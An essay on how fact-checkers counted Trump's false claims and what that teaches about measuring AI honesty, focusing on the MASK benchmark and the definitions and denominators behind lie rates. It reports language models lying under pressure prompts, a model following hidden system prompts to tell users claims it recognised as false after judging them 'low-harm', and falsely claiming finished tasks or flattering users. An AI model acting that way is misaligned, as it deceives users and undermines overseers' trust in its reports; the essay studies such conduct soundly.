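# Counting Lies: What Fact-Checking Research Teaches the Evaluation of AI Honesty

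## What a count of lies is made of

Political fact-checkers compare what public figures say with the available evidence and publish a verdict. One of the best-known results of this work is a database that reporters at The Washington Post kept through Donald Trump's first term as US president, from January 2017 to January 2021. The final count was 30,573 false or misleading claims, or about 21 a day (Kessler, Rizzo and Kelly, 2021, *Trump’s false or misleading claims total 30,573 over 4 years*). Researchers who test artificial intelligence for honesty now publish similar-looking figures, such as that one system lied in 27% of cases and another in 63%. Every such figure depends on decisions about what to count, which fact-checkers have been making and arguing over for about two decades.

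### What the Post counted

The Post's team went through every Trump speech, news conference, rally and interview, and more than 25,000 tweets. They added a statement to the database if it might merit at least two "Pinocchios" on the newspaper's scale, which runs from one for a shading of the facts to four for a whopper. They entered a claim only once per speech, even if Trump repeated it, but made a new entry if he repeated it at the next rally. They left out most retweets, and also Facebook posts, which often duplicated the tweets. These rules appear in NDTV's *As President, Trump Made 30,573 False Claims; Nearly Half In Final Year* (2021), a reprint of the Post's closing report.

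So the database holds only claims judged false or misleading. Markowitz, Levine and colleagues (2023) note in *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* that the data the Post gave them contained claims with two to four Pinocchios and no true statements. That is reasonable for a catalogue of falsehoods, but it means the database doesn't show how many checkable statements Trump made in total. Without that total, we can't calculate what share of them the 30,573 claims represent.

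By the Post's count, Trump averaged about six false or misleading claims a day in his first year, 16 in his second, 22 in his third and 39 in his last. On 2 November 2020, the day before the election, the Post recorded 503, more than the 492 it recorded in his first hundred days. A day is a poor denominator, though, because a president who speaks for two hours has far more chances to say something false than one who speaks for ten minutes. The Post reported that Trump's campaign rallies grew longer, and that nearly half of all the claims came from rallies and Twitter. The rise from six to 39 could mean that a larger share of what Trump said was false, that he said more, or (most likely) both, and we can't tell from the database how much each contributed.

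The same gap makes comparisons between speakers unreliable. The Washington Times (2021) reported the Post's totals for each president's first hundred days as 67 for Joe Biden and 511 for Trump (other reports give 78 and 492), and added that Biden made far fewer public appearances. Talking less seems unlikely to explain the whole difference, but we can't tell from the counts alone how much it explains.

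Daniel Dale of CNN also counted false claims over those hundred days. Political Wire's *Fact-Checking Joe Biden* (2021) quotes him as finding 214 by Trump, fewer than half the Post's number, and 29 by Biden. Dale wrote of "false" claims and the Post of "false or misleading" ones, which may explain part of the difference. On any of these figures, Trump's total is between six and eight times Biden's. Two counters are thin evidence, but they suggest that counters who each apply one set of rules to both speakers can find similar ratios even when their totals differ widely.

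The Post's database mostly avoided the word "lie". Glenn Kessler, who ran the project, told the Columbia Journalism Review in *Glenn Kessler Believes Fact-Checkers Are Getting Easier to Ignore* (2025) that the word was a "conversation-stopper" and that using it moved a fact-checker towards opinion. He recalled making an exception when Trump denied knowing about payments to the actress Stormy Daniels and a tape then surfaced of Trump discussing them. PolitiFact, another fact-checking organisation, has a policy of reserving the word for its annual "Lie of the Year", according to Jacobson's *What we learned from investigating presidential falsehoods* (2026).

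The caution is justified because a lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false, made so that someone will accept it as true. A speaker who believes a false statement has made an error. The tape showed what Trump knew, but the Post had no such evidence for most of the 30,573 entries. It didn't need any, because it was assessing his statements rather than his beliefs. The database therefore counts false and misleading claims, an unknown share of which were lies.

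### How fact-checkers reach a verdict

Three organisations dominate political fact-checking in the United States. Brooks Jackson, a former reporter, and the academic Kathleen Hall Jamieson founded FactCheck.org in 2003 with backing from a policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania. PolitiFact began in 2007 as a project of a Florida newspaper, the St. Petersburg Times. That same year, the Post started its Fact Checker column as a temporary feature for the 2008 campaign, and it made the column permanent under Kessler in 2011. Snopes, also well known, covers rumours of all kinds as well as politics.

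Ballotpedia's *The methodologies of fact-checking* describes the similar steps that the three political outlets followed in the mid-2010s. A reporter picked a claim that evidence could settle, preferring claims that mattered to many readers. The reporter asked the speaker's office for its source, then consulted government data, earlier news coverage and, especially at PolitiFact, experts who would speak on the record. Kessler, after decades in Washington, preferred to trust his own judgement. At PolitiFact, the writer then proposed a rating to a panel of three editors, two of whom had to agree. Lucas Graves, a researcher who sat in on 25 of these meetings, reported that they often took 10 to 15 minutes, though a few disagreements lasted hours.

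PolitiFact's scale, the Truth-O-Meter, has six steps: True, Mostly True, Half True, Mostly False, False and Pants on Fire. The last is for claims that are inaccurate and ridiculous. Half True is for statements that are partly accurate but omit important details or take things out of context. PolitiFact also publishes checks without a rating. Hine explains in *100 fact-checks from the Trump administration’s first 100 days* that these are edited, but the editors don't vote on them.

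According to RJI's *World of trade-offs*, the Post's scale began when Michael Dobbs, the column's first writer, imagined a nose that grew with the size of the falsehood, and an editor turned the idea into a rating of one to four Pinocchios. One Pinocchio means selective telling of the truth without outright falsehood. Two mean significant omissions or exaggerations, and the Post's guide adds that factual error "may be involved but not necessarily". Three mean a significant factual error or an obvious contradiction. The Trump database starts at two Pinocchios, so it can include statements that are accurate word for word but give a wrong impression.

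These scales measure more than how far a claim is from the truth. Kessler would raise a rating when a politician kept repeating a figure that fact-checkers had already debunked, and he told CJR that he gave no Pinocchios to a politician who admitted the error. FactCheck.org uses no scale, because Jackson thought there was no agreed method for rating statements that fall between clearly true and provably false. His concern was reasonable, since Markowitz and colleagues found that the Post and PolitiFact almost always agreed that a claim was false but agreed only moderately on how false it was.

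Unlike the Post, PolitiFact also rates true statements, so it can report a percentage. By early 2024 it had checked 1,000 of Trump's claims, and Sherman, Abels and colleagues (2024) report in *What PolitiFact learned in 1,000 fact-checks of Donald Trump* that it rated about 76% of them Mostly False or worse. But PolitiFact's journalists choose which claims to check, often because something about them sounds wrong, so 76% is not the chance that Trump's next sentence is false.

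### How an AI honesty test works

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to write replies to prompts, which are text from a person or another program. Researchers compare models using a benchmark, which is a fixed set of prompts with a rule for scoring the answers. If thirty models each answer 1,500 prompts, they produce 45,000 answers. That is too many for people to read closely, so researchers usually have a judge model label them. A judge model is a second language model with instructions for sorting the answers into categories.

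Most tests of this kind measure accuracy, or how often a model's beliefs match the facts. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) is designed to measure honesty separately, by comparing a model's statements with its own beliefs. Each of its roughly 1,500 examples concerns a simple fact, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. A pressure prompt gives the model a reason to say something false about that fact. A later paper that uses the benchmark, *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), lists six types of pressure, including requests to continue a draft that already contains falsehoods and tests of whether the model will invent statistics. The MASK researchers separately ask the model neutral questions about the same fact and take a consistent answer as its belief. A judge model identifies the position each reply takes, and ordinary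 software compares the positions. If the statement under pressure contradicts the belief, the example counts as a lie. If they match, it counts as honest, even when the belief is wrong. Evasive answers and cases where the model shows no stable belief form a separate category.

Unlike the Post's database, this records the honest answers alongside the lies and provides some imperfect evidence of what the speaker believed. Among ten leading models of early 2025, all since superseded, the share of examples with a lie ranged from 26.6% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for xAI's Grok 2.

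### The lie rate as a fraction

All of this fits into one line:

lie rate = number of lies ÷ number of opportunities to lie

The denominator of a lie rate matters as much as the numerator. Ren and colleagues divide by all the examples, including those where the model evaded the question or showed no stable belief. This makes Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 26.6%, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, at 28.0%, look about equally honest. Yet Claude answered honestly in 47.6% of the examples and Llama in only 21.6%, because Llama neither lied nor answered honestly in about half of them. If the lies are divided only by the definite answers, whether honest or dishonest, Claude's rate becomes 36% and Llama's 56%. Both calculations are legitimate, and "lie rate" alone could mean either. The first measures how often a pressure prompt leads to a lie, and the second measures how often a definite answer is a lie.

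Anyone who calculates such a fraction has to decide five things: what counts as a lie, what evidence shows the speaker's belief, what counts as one case, which cases to examine, and who labels them and by what standard. The Post and MASK made very different choices.

| Choice | The Post's database | MASK |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Definition | False or misleading claims, including some without factual error | A statement that contradicts the model's own belief |
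| Evidence of belief | None required | Answers to neutral questions about the same fact |
| Unit | One claim, once per venue | One pressure prompt |
| Sample | Nearly all of Trump's public remarks, and his tweets | About 1,500 situations written to give a model a reason to lie |
| Rating | Reporters at the Post | A judge model, compared with human labels on 150 examples |

The sample row alone is reason enough not to compare the two results directly. The Post covered Trump's days as they came, including the dull ones. MASK uses only situations written to make lying tempting, so its 26.6% is a rate under temptation and doesn't estimate how often the same model lies to someone who wants a recipe.

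Changing just one of the five can change the figure a lot. Suppose a tester holds two conversations with a model, and in each the model gives five answers containing four factual claims apiece, for a total of ten answers and 40 claims. Everyone agrees on the definition, on what the model believes and on the labels, and they find three lies, two in the first conversation and one in the second, each in a different answer. The same behaviour gives a different lie rate depending on the unit the tester counts. The rate is 3 out of 40 claims (7.5%), 3 out of 10 answers (30%) or 2 out of 2 conversations, in which case the tester can truthfully report that the model lied in 100% of cases.

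### Asking again

AI testers have an advantage over fact-checkers because they can run a model again, under the same conditions or different ones. Trump's 503 claims on the eve of the 2020 election came from one set of rallies, in front of particular crowds. No fact-checker can find out whether he would have made 300 the second time, or what he would have answered to a calm question that morning. Even recording the claims once was hard work. Kessler called compiling the database "exhausting", and the Post limited later efforts to a president's first hundred days.

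A model's answers to the same prompt often vary, because it usually chooses its words partly at random. Ren and colleagues ran each pressure prompt ten times and counted an example as a lie if the model lied in any of the ten runs. This raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's figure from 26.6% to 42.1%. If the model had been equally likely to lie on every prompt, with a 26.6% risk each time, it would have lied at least once on about 95% of the examples. The lies must therefore be concentrated on certain prompts. The model lied repeatedly on some, but on 58% of the examples it did not lie in any of the ten runs.

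## Deciding what will count as a lie

The definition of a lie determines what goes into the numerator, and philosophers have never agreed on one. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), James Mahon calls the most widely accepted version traditional. Under this definition, which is close to the one already given, a lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false, made to another person so that they will believe it. Each of the definition's four conditions excludes something a tester might otherwise count as a lie.

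### The four conditions

A liar has to state something, in words or in signs with an agreed meaning, such as a nod. A single man who wears a wedding ring may deceive people, but he hasn't lied to them. Mahon rejects the phrase "lies of omission" and holds that every lie is an act of commission. Silence counts as a statement only where it has an agreed meaning. For example, a court in California treated a prospective juror's failure to raise his hand as a negative answer and found him guilty of perjury.

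The speaker also has to believe that the statement is false, whether or not it really is. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner who wants to mislead his guards tells them that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery. By chance the comrade is there, and the guards arrest him. The prisoner lied, although what he said was true. Conversely, a politician who announces that the enemy has weapons of mass destruction, and believes it, is mistaken, not lying, if there are no weapons.

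The same condition excludes misleading truths, which philosophers call palters. In an example from the encyclopedia, John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. Mary tries to deceive John without lying by answering that Valentino has been ill with mononucleosis for two weeks. This is true, but she went on a date with Valentino the night before.

The traditional definition also requires an addressee, someone the speaker thinks can understand the statement and form beliefs from it. Mahon says that under this definition nobody can lie to a goldfish, a dog or a robot. If he is right, an AI agent that sends a false report to another AI agent isn't lying, however much trouble the report causes. Some philosophers reject this restriction, and AI testers have good reason to agree with them, since models now delegate work to other models.

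The last condition is that the speaker intends the addressee to believe the statement. This usually excludes jokes, irony, novels and plays. It doesn't exclude white lies, because a lie doesn't have to do harm. A child who falsely says she has no homework has lied even if nobody believes her.

Deception is broader than lying. It covers any way of causing or trying to cause a false belief, including palters, silence, and a suitcase packed to make a thief think the house will be empty. (Mahon keeps the verb "deceive" for attempts that succeed, but a test of a model's conduct should count the failures too.)

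Indifference to the truth is harder to classify. Someone who quotes a figure without knowing or caring whether it is right doesn't believe it to be false, so on the traditional definition they aren't lying. The philosopher Thomas Carson would say they are, because he thinks it is enough that the speaker doesn't believe the statement. This matters for language models, which sometimes invent statistics on subjects where they seem to have no settled belief. MASK labels such cases "no belief" and doesn't count them as lies.

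### Why fact-checkers seldom write "lie"

The Post was not the only newsroom to be cautious about the word "lie". American newsrooms argued about it publicly in January 2017, when Trump had just taken office and had made false claims about the size of his inauguration crowd and about millions of illegal votes. Ingram (2017) reported in *When Should Journalists Use the ‘L’ Word?* that CNN was willing to use the word and The New York Times increasingly so. National Public Radio refused, saying its reporters could not know what Trump was thinking. Gerard Baker, editor of The Wall Street Journal, said the word implied "a deliberate intent to mislead".

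Baker wrote in a clarification that he had only promised to be careful with the word "lie", and he had not forbidden it (quoted in Roush, 2017, *WSJ's Baker*). That June, he said that Trump "probably lies a lot" and that he had reasonable grounds for thinking so (Roush, 2017, *WSJ editor*). But he distinguished between what he might think and what his reporters could state as fact. This seems to me the strongest version of the cautious position, because it allows that a journalist may be fairly sure of a lie and still lack the evidence to print the word.

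The Times thought it sometimes had the evidence. Its executive editor, Dean Baquet, defended calling Trump's illegal-votes claim a lie by saying that the paper could discern intent because Trump had made the claim before (Poynter, 2017). Repetition alone is weak evidence, though. It may show that a speaker has heard the correction, but not that he accepted it. PolitiFact's editor saw signs of both belief and disbelief in Trump (Holan, 2018, *Why PolitiFact doesn’t use the word ‘lie’*). He often laughed at his own statements at rallies, which she took as a sign that he didn't believe everything he said. At other times he seemed to her completely convinced of things that were objectively wrong.

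Ingram proposed a way round the problem, which was to call a statement a lie if there is abundant evidence against it that the speaker should have known about. He compared this to a legal test of "willful disregard" for the truth. Under that test, the White House can't defend Trump's claims about illegal votes by saying that he "believes what he believes". This prevents speakers from escaping the charge by deceiving themselves first, but it no longer distinguishes liars from stubborn or careless people who are wrong.

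Journalists were also cautious about the word "lie" because of its effect on readers. Michael Oreskes of NPR thought the word pushed people away, and Baquet, whom Holan quotes, worried that readers would focus on it instead of on what Trump had said. Ingram doubted that softer words would win over anyone who already distrusted a newspaper. The argument about evidence applies directly to AI, but this one about audiences has little bearing on how to score a laboratory test.

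Kessler made his exception over the Stormy Daniels payments in 2018, when the Post had already documented more than 4,000 false or misleading claims. According to the Associated Press story *News media hesitate to use ‘lie’ for Trump’s misstatements*, he relied on a plea deal by Trump's former lawyer Michael Cohen, which he regarded as "indisputable evidence" of deliberate dishonesty. Requiring proof that strong makes it safe to use the word "lie", but such evidence is available for too few statements to calculate a lie rate.

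"False or misleading" avoids the question of intent, but it is imprecise. Markowitz and colleagues point out that real statements often mix true and false content, and that fact-checking organisations may differ over what counts as misleading. The word could refer to what the speaker was trying to do, what an ordinary listener would conclude, or the facts left out. A fact-checker can publish a paragraph explaining which of these was the problem, but a lie rate is a single number, so the tester has to choose a rule for what counts as misleading beforehand.

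### Four rules an AI test can use

The simplest rule is to count every falsehood. The tester needs only the model's statement and the facts. Few people defend this as a definition of lying, because it treats every honest mistake as a lie and misses both palters (true statements meant to mislead) and lies that happen to be true. Yet AI developers used something close to it for years. TruthfulQA, a benchmark from 2022, measures how often a model produces plausible misinformation, such as popular misconceptions. Ren and colleagues complain that developers often mistook such tests for tests of honesty. They cite Anthropic, which in 2023 described its honesty evaluations as checking whether models gave "accurate and factual information".

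Among 27 models that Ren and colleagues compared, those trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs but to be less honest on MASK. The rank correlations with computing power, on a scale from −1 to 1, were 0.87 for accuracy and −0.60 for honesty. A developer who mistook an accuracy test for an honesty test would have concluded that models trained with more computing power were more honest, the opposite of the MASK result.

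A more forgiving rule counts only negligent falsehoods. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) defines these as statements that are unacceptably likely to be false, where it should have been feasible for an AI system to recognise this. The assessor considers what information the system had, how well contemporary AI understands the subject, and how much certainty the context demands, but not why the system made the statement. This is close to Ingram's test for politicians, except that *Truthful AI* doesn't claim that every negligent falsehood is a lie. It describes negligent falsehood as a generalisation of lying that is easier to assess.

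Evans and colleagues had three reasons for not judging AI systems by what they believe. First, a developer who wanted a system that could lie might build it so that nobody could tell what it believed. Second, a company can arguably lie even when its spokesperson doesn't, if she repeats a falsehood that she believes but her colleagues know to be false. A network of AI components could likewise produce falsehoods without any component contradicting its own beliefs. Third, if training rewards a system both for honesty and for saying something false, the system can satisfy both demands by coming to believe the falsehood, much as a politician might deceive himself before deceiving others. They call this "strategic delusion".

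The negligence rule has weaknesses too. It misses palters, and it can't distinguish careless falsehoods from deliberate ones. Somebody also has to decide what counts as "unacceptably likely" to be false, and Evans and colleagues expect the answer to change as AI improves. That is sensible for a safety standard, but it makes scores hard to compare over time. A mistake that was excusable in 2021 might be negligent in 2026, so a model could give the same answers and get a worse score.

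MASK counts a statement as a lie when it contradicts the model's own belief. The tester therefore has to observe the belief as well as the statement, which is a large task. This lets the rule exclude honest errors and include lies that happen to be true. The rule misses palters and omissions, and Ren and colleagues acknowledge that they measure only lies of commission. It also misses the self-deluded system that worried Evans and colleagues.

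Ren and colleagues define lying as including an intention that someone believe the statement, but they don't check for that intention when scoring. They tried to build it into the prompts instead. Many prompts ask for things that could plausibly deceive somebody, such as grant proposals and press statements. The researchers left out obvious role-play and silly requests, such as asking a model to say that the Moon is made of cheese. This is a reasonable solution, but it means that whether a lie recorded by MASK is really a lie depends on the prompt. If the model takes a prompt for a game, its response will still be scored as a lie.

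The remaining rule counts every statement made with the intention to mislead, whether or not the words are false. The philosopher Sissela Bok defines a lie as "any intentionally deceptive message that is stated". This rule includes palters, which the other three rules leave out, but the tester needs evidence of what the model was trying to achieve. That evidence might come from the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, or from changing the incentive and seeing whether the statement changes with it. The rule leaves out falsehoods that the speaker doesn't expect anyone to believe.

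Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 contains a measure of this kind. (A system card is the report on tests and risks that a developer publishes when it releases a model.) In an automated audit, AI investigators ran about 4,100 investigations of the model, and one of the resulting scores is for "unprompted intentional deception of human users". Anthropic separately scores omissions, meaning failures to mention facts that the user would clearly find important. I think separate scores are better than one figure for dishonesty, because lies and omissions require different evidence.

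### Six answers, four totals

Suppose a shop uses a language model to answer questions about an electric bicycle. The bicycle has a range of 40 km, and its maker has recalled it because of faulty brakes. The model knows both facts. Suppose also, unrealistically, that a tester can see exactly what the model believes and intends. The model gives six answers, and the tester applies each rule exactly as written.

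| Answer and circumstances | Any falsehood | Negligent falsehood | Contradicts belief | Intent to mislead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "It goes 80 km on one charge." The model wants the sale. | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "It weighs 20 kg." It weighs 24 kg, but the maker's data sheet, the only source available, has a misprint. | Yes | No | No | No |
| "The frame is aluminium." The product page gives steel, and the model misread it. | Yes | Yes | No | No |
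| "None of our customers has complained about the brakes." True, because the bicycle went on sale this morning. The model wants the customer to think the brakes are sound. | No | No | No | Yes |
| "It can outrun a cheetah." The customer asked for a comic advertisement. | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Delivery takes three days." True, but the model keeps quiet about the recall so that the customer won't hear of it. | No | No | No | No |
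| **Total** | **4 of 6 (67%)** | **3 of 6 (50%)** | **2 of 6 (33%)** | **2 of 6 (33%)** |

Under the traditional definition, a lie must contradict what the speaker believes and be intended to mislead. Only the first answer meets both requirements, so the rate is 17%. The rate for the same six answers therefore ranges from 17% to 67% depending on the definition, even with no disagreement about the facts.

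The two rates of 33% are in some ways more worrying than the gap between 17% and 67%, because two testers could publish the same figure and think they had confirmed each other's work when they agreed on only one lie. One tester would also have counted a joke, and the other a palter about dangerous brakes.

None of the four rules catches the last answer, which may be the most dangerous of the six. Each rule applies only when something is wrong with a statement, and the statement about delivery is fine. To catch such cases, a tester has to list in advance the facts an honest assistant would volunteer, and people will disagree about what belongs on the list.

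### Can a system without intentions lie?

The example assumed that the model had beliefs and intentions that the tester could see. There is a simple argument that it has neither. Lying requires believing that a statement is false and intending somebody to accept it. On this view, a language model produces likely text without believing or intending anything. Like a broken thermometer, it can produce falsehoods but can't lie, so a "lie rate" for a model makes no sense.

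Evans and colleagues accepted part of this in 2021. They thought it unclear whether systems of that time, such as OpenAI's GPT-3, had beliefs. But they argued that the harm from a lie doesn't depend on whether the system has beliefs. They proposed defining an AI lie without reference to beliefs, as a false statement that some process has strongly selected for the speaker's benefit, with little or no selection for truth.

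A tester can look for this by varying the circumstances. If the model still claims that the bicycle has an 80 km range when the true range is 30 or 60 km, the claim doesn't depend on the facts. If the model drops the claim when a shorter range would sell better, the claim depends on the benefit. By Evans and colleagues' definition, a falsehood that varies with the benefit rather than the facts, across many such changes, is a lie, regardless of what happens inside the model. Some writers on human and animal deception take a similar view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes one definition of lying as behaviour "the function of which is to provide others with false information".

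Another reply, from some philosophers, is that even human lies need no intention to deceive. Carson imagines a student who cheated on an exam and denies it to the dean. The student knows that the dean knows. He denies it only because the dean never punishes anyone who hasn't confessed, and he doesn't care whether the dean believes him. Most people would probably still call this a lie. Carson's explanation is that the student "warrants" his statement, meaning he guarantees its truth, at least implicitly, in a setting where people are entitled to take him at his word. Mahon questions whether Carson's theory covers the case, since the dean isn't relying on any guarantee. The idea is still useful for AI, because a tester can judge the setting from the prompt. For example, customers are entitled to a straight answer when they ask a shop's assistant about battery range, but they don't expect one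 when they ask for a comic advertisement.

Ren and colleagues avoid the question of whether a model "truly" believes anything and look for consistency instead. If a model names Paris as the capital of France and also sends a traveller to Paris when asked for directions to the capital, it is using the information the way a person uses a belief. I agree with the objection that this doesn't show a human kind of belief, but that mostly affects what the figure should be called. The statement "The model contradicted its own neutral answers in 27% of cases" would be true and worth knowing even if no machine had ever lied.

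The objection has also become harder to maintain. GPT-3 gave its answers without written reasoning, but Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1, under pressure in MASK, sometimes recognised in its reasoning that a claim was false and then made the claim anyway. Such reasoning is imperfect evidence of what a model knows, and Anthropic also found this model unusually good at controlling what it writes there. It is still more direct evidence than the Post had for most of its 30,573 entries.

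### Lying on instruction

Those cases raise a different problem, because the model was following instructions. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, Fable for general use and Mythos for vetted customers. Anthropic ran Mythos 5.1 on 904 public MASK prompts and measured how often it did not contradict its own belief. The result was about 85%, compared with 91% for its predecessor, Mythos 5. (An evasive answer doesn't contradict a belief, so evasion helps this score.)

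Anthropic attributes the fall to system prompts, which are standing instructions from the operator, usually a business that has built a product on the model. The user typically doesn't see them. Mythos 5.1 was more willing than recent Claude models to go along when a system prompt steered it towards claims it knew to be false. These included claims that the moon landing was faked and that aliens built the pyramids, as well as various stories about Denver's airport. In its reasoning, it cited the system prompt and its belief that the response was "low-harm" as grounds for complying.

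It is unclear who is lying here, because the four conditions no longer all apply to one speaker. The model makes the statement and, as far as anyone can tell, believes it is false. The operator supplies the purpose. The user, who may not know about the instruction, is the addressee.

Press officers are in a similar position, and people don't usually excuse them for lying on instruction. If a press officer knows that a factory is leaking chemicals but tells reporters it is safe because her employer told her to, she and her employer have both lied, and both are to blame. If she sincerely repeats what her employer told her, only the employer has lied. On this comparison, Mythos 5.1 is in the position of the officer who knows about the leak.

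An actor also says false things on instruction, but nobody calls it lying, because his audience knows he is following a script and he doesn't intend them to believe the lines. If he slipped in a line to convince them that he was really dying, he would be lying on the traditional definition, even on stage. So the audience's knowledge excuses him, rather than the script. A servant who tells a visitor that "Madam is not at home" has the same excuse if the visitor understands this as a polite way of saying that she doesn't want company. If the visitor takes it literally, and the servant means him to, it is a lie.

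Whether an AI model's false statement counts as a lie depends heavily on what the user knows. If a user asks for a conversation with a fictional conspiracy theorist, the model is playing a role. If a user sincerely asks whether people landed on the moon, and a hidden system prompt makes the model say no, it is acting like a press officer who gives the employer's line regardless of belief. The model could say the same words and contradict the same belief in both cases.

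MASK also contains prompts that fit neither comparison. In some, the model lies directly to a user, and in others it produces material that could deceive somebody else. A user who asks for a false press statement knows it is false, and the model's role is closer to a speechwriter's. If the user publishes the statement, the user has lied to the public with the model's help. Giving that help is bad, and a developer should want to know how often it happens, but a rate that combines it with lying to the user measures two kinds of conduct.

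The strongest case for blaming only the operator treats the model as equipment. Mahon notes that people can lie to each other through things that aren't persons, for example by typing false answers into a cash machine, and nobody accuses the machine of lying. Some philosophers would also excuse a speaker who has no free choice. Under Alan Donagan's definition, a person who speaks under duress can't be lying. Unlike a cash machine, however, a language model can refuse, and models do. Mythos 5.1 also appears to have weighed the harm before it complied. That makes it hard to describe the model as a mere channel for the operator's words.

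Blaming only the operator also gives an odd result when the operator is sincere. If someone who runs a website really believes that the moon landing was faked, and instructs the model to say so, he isn't lying. If the model can't lie either, nobody has lied, even though the model told the user something it recognised as false. Evans and colleagues would avoid this problem by asking only whether the system stated a negligent falsehood, and then looking for responsibility among its developers and the people who instructed it. This works well for regulation. For measuring honesty, I would count the statement as the model's lie whenever the model knew it was false and the user had no reason to expect a performance, and I would hold the operator responsible as well if he also knew.

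The "low-harm" reasoning doesn't change that verdict, because white lies are still lies. But "low-harm" could mean either that a false belief about the pyramids would do little damage or that nobody was likely to believe the claim. The second reading weakens the case for an intention to deceive, and some of these claims are similar to the claim that the Moon is made of cheese, which Ren and colleagues kept out of their benchmark. Anthropic doesn't separate the two readings, but a tester could do so by rerunning the same prompts with a line stating that the reader will rely on the answer. If the model still complied, the harmless-joke explanation would look much weaker.

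Elsewhere in the same system card, Anthropic's audit found Mythos 5.1 "somewhat more honest" than earlier models. It was less likely to claim falsely that it had finished a task, and it flattered users less. This is consistent with the MASK result because those audit scores mostly concern what the model does without being told to mislead anyone. The audit separately scores whether the model obeys instructions to deceive a user. A developer that published only one combined lie rate could have reported this model as more or less honest than its predecessors, depending on how many test prompts told it to lie.

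## Telling lies from errors

Whether a false statement is a lie depends on what the speaker believed, and nobody can observe a belief directly. People who judge politicians infer their beliefs from what they keep saying, from documents and sometimes from their choice of words. AI testers have similar clues, and they can also ask the same model the question again without the pressure that may have led to the false answer.

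### What observers infer about politicians

In late 2018, the Post made repetition a criterion for a new rating, the "Bottomless Pinocchio". It applied to claims that had already received three or four Pinocchios and that the same politician had repeated at least 20 times. After that many repetitions, Kessler wrote, as quoted by TheBlaze, there could be "no question the politician is aware that his or her facts are wrong". Fourteen of Trump's claims qualified at once, and no other politician came close, according to TheWrap's *Washington Post Fact Checker Introduces Whole New Category for Trump Era*.

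Kessler's argument rests partly on a comparison with other politicians. Most of them, he says in the Washington Examiner's *Washington Post launches new Bottomless Pinocchio category just for Trump*, quickly drop a claim that has earned four Pinocchios, either from a sense of duty or because they fear political damage. Trump had made one claim, about the wall on the Mexican border, 86 times before the 2018 midterm elections. But as with his claim about illegal votes, repetition doesn't show that he accepted the corrections. A politician who thinks the Post is biased will hear its verdict and discount it, and someone who tells a story 86 times may become surer of it.

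A document can show that a false statement was a lie if it reveals what the speaker knew at the time, as Kessler thought Michael Cohen's plea deal did for Trump's denials about the Stormy Daniels payments. Official statistics usually can't, because they may prove a claim false without showing whether the speaker had read them. Few statements can be checked against evidence as good as the plea deal, so some researchers have looked for signs of lying in the words themselves.

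Van Der Zee, Poppe and colleagues (2021), in *A Personal Model of Trumpery*, built a lie detector for Donald Trump's tweets. They collected the tweets from his account between February and April 2018 and used the Post's fact-checks to label them. After removing retweets, duplicates and tweets with long quotations, they had 469, of which 142 were factually incorrect. A program measured about a hundred features of each tweet, such as the share of negations, pronouns and angry words. The researchers reasoned that lying might change how a person writes, because it can take more effort and stir up stronger feelings, while an honest mistake shouldn't, because the writer's state of mind is the same as when he is right.

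The incorrect tweets were longer than the correct ones, at about 40 words against 31, and had more than twice the share of negations, more angry words and fewer positive ones. A statistical model using 13 such features classified 73% of the tweets correctly. On 484 tweets from the previous three months, which the researchers hadn't used to build the model, it was right 74% of the time. They concluded that Trump's incorrect tweets were not random mistakes.

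The 74% accuracy is less impressive than it sounds. In the second set, 77% of the tweets were correct, so a program that labelled every tweet "correct" would have scored higher. That program would have missed all 111 incorrect tweets, while the researchers' model found 76 of them. But more than half of the tweets the model flagged, 92 in all, were correct.

The difference in wording also has a possible explanation other than lying. Van Der Zee and colleagues counted a tweet as correct unless the Post had flagged it, and the Post didn't flag opinions or unverifiable claims. The "correct" tweets contained more positive words, religious words and mentions of other accounts, which suggests that many were thanks, congratulations or holiday greetings. A model can distinguish a greeting from an angry claim about trade without detecting any lies. The researchers checked whether length or topic explained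 the result, and leaving out those features reduced accuracy by only four or five percentage points. A better test would compare Trump's false claims with true claims he made on the same subjects and in the same mood. Without that comparison, the study is moderate evidence that the incorrect tweets weren't all innocent mistakes, and weak evidence about any single tweet.

### Checking content instead of demeanour

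Levine (2022), in *Content, context, cues, and demeanor in deception detection*, doubts that cues reveal much about whether a specific statement is true. Timothy Levine is a communication researcher known for truth-default theory, which holds that people believe what others tell them unless something makes them suspicious. In experiments, people are poor at spotting lies from behaviour. Markowitz and colleagues, who include Levine, cite an average accuracy of 54%, where guessing would give 50%, and people correctly identify fewer than half of the lies.

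They probably do even worse in ordinary life. Participants in an experiment know they are supposed to look for lies, but people often don't consider deception when nobody has raised the question. *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* puts their success rate at catching lies as they happen close to zero.

The theory recommends comparing what the speaker said with outside evidence or existing knowledge, and giving little weight to how the speaker behaved. Fact-checkers already work this way. But this method alone can show only that a statement is false, not that the speaker lied. If a minister says crime fell last year and police figures show it rose, she may have misread the table, trusted a careless adviser or lied. To call her claim a lie, an observer also needs evidence of what she believed when she spoke.

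### How MASK establishes a belief

MASK gets this evidence from the model's own answers through belief elicitation, which means asking the model the same question neutrally to learn what it takes to be true. Ren and colleagues use the following procedure.

1. The tester gives the model a pressure prompt and records the reply.
2. The tester then asks about the same fact three times without the pressure.
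3. If the fact is a yes-or-no matter, the tester adds two indirect questions about related details. A model that really takes the US poverty rate in 2020 to have been above 5% should also give answers that fit with this.
4. A judge model records which position each reply takes. "Some people say" doesn't count as a position, but "all scientific evidence indicates" does.
5. If the neutral replies conflict, or show that the model doesn't know, the example goes into the "no belief" category and can't count as a lie.
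6. Otherwise, software compares the belief with the statement under pressure. If they differ, the model has lied. If the model avoided taking a position under pressure, it has evaded.

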